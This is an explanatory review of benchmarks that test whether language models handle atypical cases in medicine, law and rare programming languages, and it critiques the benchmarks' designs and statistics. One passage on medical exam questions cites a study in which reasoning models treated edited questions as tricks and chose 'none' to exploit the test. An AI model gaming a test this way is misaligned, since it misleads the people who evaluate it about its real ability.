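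Real patients with unusual presentations are a poor test of this habit, because they may also have different diseases, vaguer symptoms or less complete records than typical patients. In a counterfactual pair, nearly every word is the same in both cases, so none of those differences can explain why a model solves one and fails the other. A correct answer to the first case also shows that the model understands the description and knows at least one of the two diseases. But researchers choose the changes deliberately, so the results don't measure how often a model would make such mistakes in a clinic.

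### How MedEinst works

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 counterfactual pairs covering 49 diseases. (They are a different team from the one behind RareAlert.) They released the benchmark in January 2026, after building it in four steps:

1. They started with 226,814 computer-generated patients from an existing collection called DDXPlus, which gives a correct diagnosis for each patient and a probability for each possible one. They kept only patients whose correct diagnosis and closest rival had almost the same probability, with a gap of less than 0.5%.
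2. A language model turned each patient's list of findings into a first-person description. This is the control case.
3. A language model picked out the phrase that best supported the correct diagnosis over its rival. It then rewrote that one sentence to give a finding typical of the rival. The result is the control's twin, which the researchers call a trap case.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the twins. A pair stayed in the benchmark if at least two of them agreed that the rival was now a plausible and likely diagnosis.

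Four physicians also reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

In one pair, a 22-year-old male smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. A relative has had a collapsed lung. In the control case, the man has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the twin, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis becomes a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The model tested on this pair diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

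### GPT-5's results

The main measure is the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = solved controls whose twin gets the old answer ÷ all solved controls

GPT-5 solved 54.3% of the controls and had a bias trap rate of 51.9%. It got both cases right in 15.8% of pairs. For every 1,000 pairs, that works out as follows:

- GPT-5 solved 543 controls.
- It gave the old answer to 282 of their twins.
- It gave the new, correct answer to 158.
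- It gave some other wrong answer to the remaining 103.

When GPT-5 solved the control, it got the twin right only 29% of the time. Guessing at random between the two diseases for each case would solve 50% of the controls, give the control's answer to 50% of the twins, and get both cases right in 25% of pairs. GPT-5 did no better overall, although a random guesser would have the advantage of knowing which two diseases to choose between.

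The researchers also had GPT-5 classify its own errors based on its written reasoning, and human experts checked a sample. In more than 35% of the errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive finding. In the others, GPT-5 mentioned it but did not think it through, or explained it away to fit the old diagnosis.

Models also have trouble identifying which detail is decisive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether six models could make a minimal change to a case that would alter the clinical answer. Only 228 of their 900 attempts (25%) were valid. More than half of the failed attempts left the answer unchanged, and about a quarter changed too much of the case. Writing such a change is harder than diagnosing a case, but the failures suggest that the models could only roughly identify which changes would alter the answer.

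### Are the control cases really typical?

Chen and colleagues describe each control as a typical presentation, but they kept only cases in which a second disease was almost equally probable. A typical collapsed lung should look much more like a collapsed lung than like anything else. MedEinst therefore compares one borderline case with another, and its results do not measure the accuracy gap between canonical and atypical cases.

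The selection may also explain why the models solved so few controls. If two diseases are equally probable, a model that relies on those probabilities can be right at most about half the time, and GPT-5's 54.3% is close to that limit.

By the same reasoning, the twins look easier than the controls. The edit removes a finding that supported the old diagnosis and adds one that supports the new diagnosis. If the evidence was evenly balanced before the edit, it should now clearly favour the new diagnosis, so a model that keeps the old one has made an avoidable error.

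That argument works only if the new finding outweighs the rest of the case, which is doubtful in the published example. A previous clot makes a pulmonary embolism more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung in a young smoker with a family history of one. A doctor would want a scan before choosing. The three judging models assessed only whether the new diagnosis was plausible and likely, and the old one could be both too. The physicians reviewed whether the intended diagnoses were appropriate, which is easier than reaching them unaided. Chen and colleagues do not report how doctors would have diagnosed the twins.

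The trap rate also leaves out every pair whose control the model failed. In a finely balanced case, a model tends to solve the control if something in the shared text already inclines it towards the old answer, and the same text makes it more likely to repeat that answer when the detail changes. Some of the 51.9% therefore probably comes from this selection, although a model that gave the new finding its proper weight would still have changed its answer.

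### Are stronger models more easily trapped?

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most controls of any models tested without added tools, but both had trap rates above 50%. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They argue that larger models learn the usual associations so well that they become overconfident in their first impression.

The results for individual models give this claim little support. The last three columns below show how each model answered the twins of the controls it solved. The figures for correct answers and for other answers follow from the published accuracy rates.

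| Model | Controls solved | Old answer | New, correct answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, has the lowest trap rate in the table because so many of its answers are wrong in some other way, and it finds the new diagnosis less often than GPT-5. Within the Qwen3 family, the larger model gave the old answer less often than the smaller one. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B got almost the same share of twins right, so greater ability did not help much on this test, but there is no general sign that it did harm. The paper reports no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness.

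In a later test of newer models, the stronger ones did better. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, childbirth and children's illnesses. Three clinicians wrote the cases in the words of a patient or parent, and changed as few details as possible to alter the diagnosis. The trap rate is stricter than MedEinst's because it counts any wrong answer to the twin. It was 50% for GLM-5, which solved 55% of the original cases, and about 26% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 77% and 82%.

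Much of that 26% could be ordinary error. GPT-5.4 also got 23% of the original cases wrong, so it failed the twins only slightly more often. Published counts for GPT-4o, which worked with reference documents, show that in one set-up it was right on 71% of the original cases and 60% of the twins. But it failed 39% of the twins whose original it had solved and 40% of all the twins, so solving the original made almost no difference to its chance of failing the twin. A trap rate on its own can make a model look fixated on the first diagnosis when it simply finds many of the cases difficult.

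A third experiment tested whether models could recover from a wrong first answer. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) began each model's response with a wrong answer, followed by a remark that the model was not sure and wanted to think more. The accuracy of MedReason, a model trained for medical reasoning, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. Larger general-purpose models, and models whose post-training rewarded correct answers, recovered better.

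### The ECR-Agent remedy

Chen and colleagues also built ECR-Agent, a system that makes a model check the evidence before it settles on a diagnosis. It runs on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model. The model first lists up to five likely diagnoses. Separately, it writes a neutral summary of the case that marks each finding as present, absent or not mentioned, so that it can't pass over one that conflicts with a likely diagnosis.

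The system then searches the medical literature for findings that distinguish the candidates. It scores each candidate, adding points for findings that match the patient and subtracting points for findings that conflict. It also subtracts points for findings that the disease should have produced but that are missing from the description. The model makes its final choice using the scores, its initial assessment and similar cases it has already solved.

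| | Controls solved | Bias trap rate | Both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40% | 43% | 12% |
| With evidence checks | 55% | 38% | 20% |
| With evidence checks and past cases | 69% | 34% | 24% |

The full system got both cases in a pair right about twice as often as Qwen3-32B alone, but mostly because it solved more controls. When it solved a control, it also solved the twin 35% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3-32B alone, which is only a small gain. The version without past cases reached 36%. So the evidence checks seem to help a little with the decisive detail, while the past cases mainly help with diagnosis in general.

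The comparison with other models also gives ECR-Agent an advantage. It had already worked through 853 cases prepared in the same way as the test cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, while the other models had no examples. It may have learned regularities in these computer-generated patients that would not help with real ones. It scored 69% on the controls, well above the limit of about half that the DDXPlus probabilities imply. Either the cases contain more information than those probabilities suggest, or the system has learned such regularities.

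### Questions written to mislead

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue suggests a response that is wrong in context. In one question, a patient on a blood thinner is drowsy, which would normally make a doctor suspect bleeding in the brain and order a scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so bleeding there is impossible, and the right choice is to gather more information.

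Another question involves an unreliable blood pressure reading in a patient with an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 followed the usual routine of repeating the measurement and suggested taking it on the forehead with a specialised cuff that does not exist.

The questions require only knowledge that a new medical graduate should have, so the errors are less likely to come from a lack of knowledge. Five physicians averaged 66%. The best of the models, all released by January 2025, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. The physicians' lead over each of them was statistically significant.

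Most of the physicians answered incorrectly on each of 20 of the 100 questions, so some of the questions may be faulty. Kim and colleagues ran each model 15 times and found that DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on 9 of those 20 questions and reliably wrong on 8. They argue that faulty questions would have produced inconsistent answers. This is weak evidence that the questions are sound, since a model can also answer a faulty question consistently.

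A retest by the same group largely overturned the result. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (January 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%. Neither it nor GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from the physicians. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25%. Models without a reasoning stage still did poorly, which suggests that working through the case before answering helps a model avoid defaulting to the familiar response.

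"Human-level" is an imprecise standard here because, with only five physicians, the true physician average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%. The questions are also public, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them. Of the 100 questions, 53 offer the option of seeking more information, which is often the right choice. A model that had become more cautious would score higher on those questions without reasoning any better, as happened with the management questions about unusual anatomy.

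mARC-QA also has no unedited versions of its questions. It can show who copes better with misleading cues, but not how much accuracy the cues cost. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such situations, and that they have not formally established that the questions measure the Einstellung effect.

### Removing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the answer options but left the patient descriptions unchanged. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the correct choice for 68 of them. Six models answered those 68 questions in their original and modified forms.

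Bedi and colleagues reasoned that the edit does not change the medicine, so a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both forms. All six did worse, by between 9 and 38 percentage points. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, later made nearly the same edit to 100 MedQA questions and tested newer models:

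| Model | Study | Original questions | Right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bedi and colleagues | 81% | 43% |
| o3-mini | Bedi and colleagues | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 93% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Afrasyab | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | Afrasyab | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | Afrasyab | 96% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Afrasyab | 96% | 94% |

The newer models lost between 2 and 10 points. Afrasyab's instructions made the task easier by telling the models that the right answer might not be listed. But Afrasyab kept all 100 questions, whereas the clinician working with Bedi and colleagues had confirmed only about two-thirds of theirs. Some of the newer models' errors may therefore be defensible answers. On MedMCQA, another set of exam questions, the same edit produced error rates of 25–41%.

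The edit in this test may make a question harder for anyone. Instead of recognising one good option, a candidate now has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong. That is especially difficult when a question asks for the best next step, because the second-best step may still be reasonable. Bedi and colleagues did not give the edited questions to doctors or students, so nobody knows how far human scores would have fallen. A drop in accuracy therefore does not show that a model was matching patterns.

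Some models may also avoid the new option for reasons unrelated to medicine. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* that leading models rarely declined to answer, even when the researchers hid the question. A model with a strong bias toward definite answers will tend to avoid "none of the other answers", however well it understands the patient's case.

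Reasoning models may have the opposite habit. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) describes a similar edit to general-knowledge exams, in which "none" was correct 25% of the time. Reasoning models chose it 56% of the time and other models 30%. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the question as a trick and "none" as the usual answer to trick questions. In Bedi and colleagues' test, "none" was correct for every edited question, so this suspicion would have raised a model's score and could account for part of the reasoning models' advantage.

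### Altered puzzles and mathematics problems

Researchers altered familiar puzzles and mathematics problems before they applied the idea to medicine. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is his sister too.

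The researchers changed only the numbers, which doesn't change how the problem is solved. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from almost 0% with one set of numbers to almost 100% with another. Models handled easier questions about the same family without these swings, so they could evidently read the text and do the arithmetic. Early reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did much better on average, but their accuracy still varied with the numbers.

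These swings differ from the Einstellung effect because no decisive detail has changed and the familiar method still works. They show that a model can solve one version of a problem without having a reliable method for solving the rest. Results from counterfactual pairs therefore call for caution, since a model that fails the altered case may be reacting to the change in wording rather than to what the change means. To separate the two, researchers would also need a version of each case with an equally small edit that leaves the answer the same.

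The reasoning models in that study date from early 2025 or before, and reasoning models have since performed at expert level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Shidara and colleagues point out. Altered puzzles also stop being good tests once they become well known. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed differently on versions of the Alice problem published before its release than on those published afterwards, and Nezhurina and colleagues infer that the older ones had leaked into its training data. When they trained a small Llama model on such problems, it went from solving almost none of them to solving most.

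## Do models handle landmark court cases better than ordinary ones?

Models that answer from memory know landmark court cases better than ordinary ones. It is much less clear whether they also apply the law less reliably to disputes with unusual facts, because the main studies vary something else, such as how rare a criminal charge is or how many steps the reasoning takes.

In law, a decision, a criminal charge or the facts of a dispute can be canonical. A landmark decision is one that later courts and textbooks keep mentioning, and high courts produce more of these than trial courts do. A charge can be common, like theft, or rare. A dispute can have standard facts, like a customer slipping on a wet shop floor.

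Landmark cases can have atypical facts. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman said that she fell ill after finding the remains of a snail in her ginger beer. The case established that manufacturers owe a duty of care to the people who use their products, and it is canonical because lawyers have written so much about that rule. Tests on landmark decisions therefore mostly measure the effect of exposure, not typicality.

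A model that can correctly output which court decided a case and what it held may still fail to apply the case, because that requires determining whether the same rule covers a new dispute with different facts. For example, a model could reproduce the rule from Donoghue v Stevenson, a case about contaminated ginger beer, and still get a claim about contaminated shampoo wrong.

### What models remembered in 2023

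In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested four models from 2023 on American federal cases. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of three levels: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They asked the models 14 kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what its central holding is.

For nine kinds of question, the researchers checked the answers against existing records. For the other five, they asked the model the same thing twice and looked for contradictions. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so this method gives a minimum rate of false answers. Overall, GPT-4 gave false answers at least 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

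With all the models and the record-checked questions combined, false answers were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. GPT-4's results on individual questions are less tidy:

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% false | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
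| What is the central holding? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |
| What is the citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |

The first row overstates how much better the model does on Supreme Court cases. Each question included the case's citation, which names the series of law reports that printed the decision. One series contains only Supreme Court cases, so the citation alone identifies the court. The series for the other two levels cover 13 and 94 courts respectively, so the model has to recall much more about those cases.

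The pattern reverses in the last row, where GPT-4 did best on the least-known decisions. Dahl and colleagues did not count "I don't know" as a false answer, and GPT-4 may have said it more often about obscure cases. They report that models rarely declined to answer overall, but it is hard to find another explanation.

Comparing Supreme Court decisions with one another avoids the problem in the first row. The researchers ranked the decisions by PageRank, which measures a case's prominence by how often other decisions cite it, giving more weight to citations from prominent decisions. False answers became less common as prominence rose. In three of the four models, they fell much faster above roughly the 90th percentile, so most of the improvement was among the most prominent tenth of decisions. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar link between exposure and accuracy on trivia questions.

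The age of a Supreme Court decision also mattered. The models did best on decisions from the decades after the Second World War and worst on the oldest and newest. Differences between regional appeals courts were smaller, with rates of roughly 68% to 76%. The models did well on the influential courts that cover New York and California, but worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. A court's prominence among lawyers therefore only partly predicts how well models do on its cases.

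When the models named the wrong author for an opinion, they often chose from a small group of judges. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion, which looks like a bias towards familiar answers. PaLM 2's preference for John McLean, who is better known for his dissents, is harder to explain.

### Later models, statutes and search

Newer models invent far fewer cases, but progress has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. Early GPT-3.5 models invented or misnamed about 25% of the cases they cited. The rate was 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

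Later models also cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations in other decisions, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Less famous cases are harder to cite correctly, so a model that cites them may make more errors without knowing less. This probably doesn't explain GPT-5.1's results, though, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases.

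The models in that experiment could choose cases they knew, but *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested them on specific ones. It described the legal issues in 1,000 recent American opinions and asked 21 models, without search, which cases each court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100.

This score probably understates what the models know. A relevant case counted as wrong if the court had not cited it, and answers were usually limited to 400 tokens, or about 300 words. The automatic grading may also be unreliable. On a related task, identifying a case from its facts, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5, 53 to 42.

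Models seem to know statutes better than court decisions. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 66.9% of the precedents in models' exam answers were false, compared with 14.8% of the laws. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, 13 proprietary models working from memory almost never cited a section that did not exist, while the small Qwen3-8B did so 19.2% of the time. The difference could arise because models see statutes more often in training, since many documents repeat the sections of a major code but few discuss most court decisions. But a guessed section number is also more likely to exist than a guessed case, even if the section is irrelevant.

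Location still affected models' accuracy in late 2024. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit, such as a landlord keeping a deposit, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were asked to cite and summarise a relevant law, and lawyers checked the summaries. Error rates differed significantly between the cities. The problems were identical, so unusual facts can't explain the difference, but the laws may be harder to summarise in some cities.

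Searching a legal database reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial research tools with search gave false or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether search helps more with obscure decisions than with famous ones.

Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find citation errors, most of which they had planted, in excerpts from legal documents. It found 84% of the errors, but its scores imply that more than half of its flags were false alarms. Limited access to legal databases hurt its performance.

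### Rare criminal charges

Two Chinese studies tested whether models can predict the outcome of a case from its facts, which requires both knowing the law and applying it. *GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) used criminal cases covering 190 charges and reported separate results for "difficult" charges. These included charges with fewer than 100 cases in the data, such as bribing an organisation, and easily confused charges, such as robbery and snatching.

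| System | Correct charge, all cases | Correct charge, difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.5% | 60.2% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| QwQ-32B with similar past cases | 89.4% | 84.6% |
| GLARE, using QwQ-32B | 89.7% | 90.7% |

The "difficult" group combines a rare charge, bribing an organisation, with robbery and snatching, which are distinguished from each other by a specific feature. The results therefore do not show how much rarity matters by itself. The first column also includes difficult charges, so the gap between difficult and ordinary charges is probably larger than the table suggests.

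The GLARE system makes the model consider similar charges, shows it past cases with explanations of why the alternatives were wrong, and lets it search for legal rules. Yang and colleagues argue that models fail on difficult charges because they lack knowledge, not because they reason badly. The table supports this only in part, because QwQ-32B lost 4 points on difficult charges while Qwen2.5-32B lost 14, although neither had outside help. Reasoning may have helped QwQ-32B recall rules it had already learned, as it did with rare facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

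GLARE's advantage also depends on the measure. Its macro F1, which gives each charge equal weight, was 88.6 on all cases and 75.7 on difficult ones, so GLARE still did badly on some charges.

*ASP2LJ* (2025) compares 420 ordinary cases with 120 rare ones. GPT-4 named the right criminal charge in 88.1% of the ordinary cases and 83.5% of the rare ones. The drop was much larger for predicting fines, where accuracy fell from 35.5% to 15.6%, and for civil judgments, where its score fell from 48 to 19 out of 100.

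The rare cases may have been harder. They involved an average of 6.9 articles of law, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary cases. The civil scores are also not quite comparable, because the ordinary set included disputes with government bodies. In addition, a case with a rare charge can still have typical facts.

### Distinguishing one case from another

Courts in countries such as Britain and the United States generally follow earlier decisions on similar facts. A lawyer who wants a different result has to distinguish the earlier case by finding a discriminative feature, meaning a difference that justifies another outcome.

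Suppose a company won a trade-secret case partly because its employees had signed confidentiality agreements. A second company without such agreements sues a former employee. The employee's lawyer will emphasise the difference, but the second company's lawyer may be able to downplay it, for instance by showing that the company kept the secret in a locked room.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of argument into three tasks in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, and released the results in October 2025. They described each case as a list of four facts that favour one side or the other, and gave models a chart of how such facts support broader legal points. A program generated the cases and worked out the correct answers from fixed rules.

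| Task | Accuracy of five reasoning models |
|---|---|
| List the differences that weaken the comparison | 100% |
| Judge whether one difference can be emphasised or downplayed | 65–92% |
| Find every difference that can be emphasised but not downplayed | 11–34% |

The study measures complexity rather than atypicality. The program built all the cases from the same list of standard facts, and no case was a more typical trade-secret dispute than another. The later tasks were harder because they involved more steps. The models easily noticed the differences between two cases but often could not work out which ones mattered.

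The sharp fall on the last task is partly due to the scoring, which counted an answer only if it was exactly right. One of the published examples has four differences to assess. A model that judges each difference correctly 79% of the time, as Qwen3's reasoning version did on the second task, would get all four right about 38% of the time if its errors were independent. That version scored 34%. GPT-5's 92% would give about 72%, but no model scored above 34%, so GPT-5 must also have had difficulty combining the steps.

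The title refers to the finding that models wrote longer reasoning when they were wrong. GPT-5 used 45% more tokens on its wrong answers to the second task than on its right ones. This doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the errors, since hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes. The doctors in Norman and colleagues' study also spent longer on the slides they got wrong. Reasoning helped overall, since a version of Qwen3 without it scored 30% on the second task and 0% on the third.

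### Older decisions

That month, the same research group published *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025). They gave models the full text of Supreme Court opinions and asked which of the Court's earlier decisions each opinion had overruled, or declared to be no longer law.

| Date of the opinion | Number | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
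| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35% | 65% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 54% | 72% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82% | 75% |

The researchers attribute the pattern to training data that consists mostly of modern legal writing, which leaves models less familiar with old vocabulary and citation styles. If so, the difficulty comes from the unfamiliar form of the text, as when a model is asked for a standard program in a rare programming language. The pattern is strong only for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed much less, and its 10-point drop could easily be chance because the oldest group has only 17 opinions.

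The models had the text of the opinions, so failing to remember them can't by itself explain the errors. Memory may still have helped with modern opinions, because a model trained on many articles about a famous overruling hardly needs the text. Older opinions might also be less clear about what they overrule, which would make them harder for lawyers too.

Dahl and colleagues' models did among their worst on the newest decisions, but GPT-5 did best on the most recent period. These results don't conflict because the tasks were different. Dahl and colleagues tested memory, and commentators had written relatively little about the newest cases when the models were trained. GPT-5 only had to read the opinions, and the recent ones are written in familiar language.

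### Law compared with medicine

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) compared models' use of reference texts in law and medicine in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. For medicine, they used MedQA, the set of exam questions that Bedi and colleagues had altered. The models answered from memory, then with a helpful text, and then with one that the researchers had changed to suggest a wrong answer.

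| Model | Subject | From memory | Helpful text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Law | 71% | 98% | 14% |
| | Medicine | 87% | 90% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Law | 63% | 93% | 13% |
| | Medicine | 84% | 86% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Law | 47% | 68% | 32% |
| | Medicine | 63% | 64% | 12% |

Helpful texts improved the legal answers far more than the medical ones, partly because the legal questions came from the same documents that the models then received. Models may also have seen the MedQA questions in training, while few people write about the links between individual EU laws. The comparison is therefore partly between well-known and obscure questions.

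Molfetta and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that misleading texts are a particular danger in law. The two GPT-OSS models resisted misleading medical texts much better than legal ones, but four of the seven models tested did worse with the medical texts, so the problem isn't specific to law. The study also doesn't test whether typicality matters, because the researchers did not grade the questions by how standard the situation was.

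Some evidence suggests that legal search tools favour frequently cited precedents over more relevant ones. If so, landmark cases could keep their advantage even when a model uses search instead of relying on memory.

### Unusual facts and exceptions to a rule

None of these studies varies how typical the facts are while keeping the legal rule the same, so they provide no direct evidence on whether atypical facts make models more likely to misapply a rule. They also don't directly compare how models handle a rule and its exceptions.

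A suitable test could start with a customer who slips on a wet shop floor. In a second version, the customer slips on a live fish that has jumped out of a tank. The facts are strange, but the shop may be liable for the same reason. In a third version, the customer sues after the usual deadline but was a child at the time of the fall. Many legal systems give children extra time to sue, so a model that applies only the usual deadline would wrongly reject this claim.

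Researchers would need to give the models the text of the rule and its exceptions, so that ignorance of the law could not explain an error. Lawyers would have to answer the same questions, since the unusual cases might confuse them too. The models might handle these cases better than expected, because published opinions over-represent unusual disputes.

People may also describe a dispute in an unusual way. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that models may make more errors when people without lawyers describe their problems in everyday terms or start from a popular misconception about the law. This is plausible but still a conjecture. To test it, researchers could give a model two accounts of a customer's slip, one from a lawyer and one from the customer, with the same relevant facts.

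## Can models program in languages they have rarely seen?

By early 2026, the best coding agents could write correct programs even in languages that hardly anyone uses, as long as they could run their code and try again. In the most awkward languages, they also relied on writing Python programs that generated the code. Models that have to answer from memory do much worse, and in some rare languages they fail almost completely.

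Code usually allows a cleaner comparison than medicine or law. Researchers can set the same problem in Python and in a rare language, give the model the rules of the rare one, and check the answers by running the code. The model has all the information it needs, and experts don't have to agree on the right answer. But some rare languages are also very strange, so a low score could be due to the model's lack of exposure or to the language being hard for everyone.

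### Eighty problems in five strange languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 problems in five esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes rather than for practical use. In principle, each language can express any computation that Python can. There are 20 problems at each of four difficulty levels, ranging from adding two integers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. A program solves a problem only if it gives exactly the right output on all six tests.

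The models received full documentation for each language. The table shows the highest score any model achieved in each language with any of five prompting methods. The middle column shows the number of projects tagged with that language on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

| Language | How a program works | GitHub projects | Problems solved (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary | 684,596 | 80 |
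| JavaScript | Ordinary | 648,084 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands change a row of numbers | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid and run in four directions | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | Functions act on functions, with no variables | 25 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a play does the calculation | 11 | 2 |

The best score was 9 out of 80, or about 11%. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in any of the five languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The best results came from showing the models the output of their programs and letting them revise up to five times.

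A short program shows why these languages are so awkward. This one, in Python, reads two digits typed together, such as 23, and prints their sum:

```
a, b = input()
print(int(a) + int(b))
```

In Brainfuck, it could look like this:

```
,>,<[->+<]++++++[->--------<]>.
```

Brainfuck stores numbers in a row of cells. The arrows move to the next or previous cell, the plus and minus signs add or subtract one from the current cell, the comma reads a character, and the full stop prints one. Commands inside square brackets repeat until the current cell reaches zero. Computers store the character "2" as 50 and "3" as 51, so the program adds these to get 101, subtracts 48 (six times eight), and prints character number 53, which is "5".

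The Brainfuck version works only if the answer has one digit. For the input 57, the Python program prints 12 and the Brainfuck program prints "<", which is character number 60. To print 12, a Brainfuck programmer has to write a routine that splits a number into digits. In an experiment that Sharma and Chopra describe, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.2, failed to solve this problem in ten attempts. It first treated the numbers as single digits and printed ";" for 5 plus 7. Some later attempts printed "12" whatever the input.

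The same agent printed "Hello World!" correctly on its first attempt. That is the standard first program in any language, and the agent's examples included a ready-made version. Sharma and Chopra say that fewer than 0.1% of the Brainfuck programs online contain code for handling ordinary decimal numbers. So even a rare language has canonical programs, and the agent did much better on those.

### Scarce data or a difficult language?

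Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to scarce training data. They argue that difficulty can't be the main cause, because AI systems have solved Olympiad mathematics problems and language models remain accurate in less common practical languages such as Rust. But an Olympiad problem is difficult in a different way from a Brainfuck program, where one misplaced arrow can break the rest of the code.

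The scores also don't closely follow the number of projects. Befunge-98 has about one twenty-fourth as many projects as Brainfuck, but the models solved more problems in it. The differences are only a few problems, so they may mean little, but they do not suggest that scarcity explains everything. Sharma and Chopra describe the languages as hard by design. They acknowledge that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as varying how often an invented language appears in a model's training data.

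The main evidence that the problems are solvable is that one of the paper's authors wrote working programs for most of them, using only the documentation that the models received. The models therefore had enough information to avoid their errors. But the paper reports no scores for other programmers, and someone who had just read the rules of Brainfuck might not solve many of the 80 problems either.

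### Two versions of the results

The web page for the first version of *EsoLang-Bench* reports an overall accuracy of only 3.8% for the best model. That figure covers all five languages, whereas the 11% is the best score in a single language, so the two are consistent. The best scores in the table add up to 17 out of 400, or about 4%, so the 3.8% is probably a similar average calculated slightly differently. The web page also gives accuracy in Python as about 90%, roughly what models score on standard tests. For the later version, the researchers tested models on the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, and the top models solved them all.

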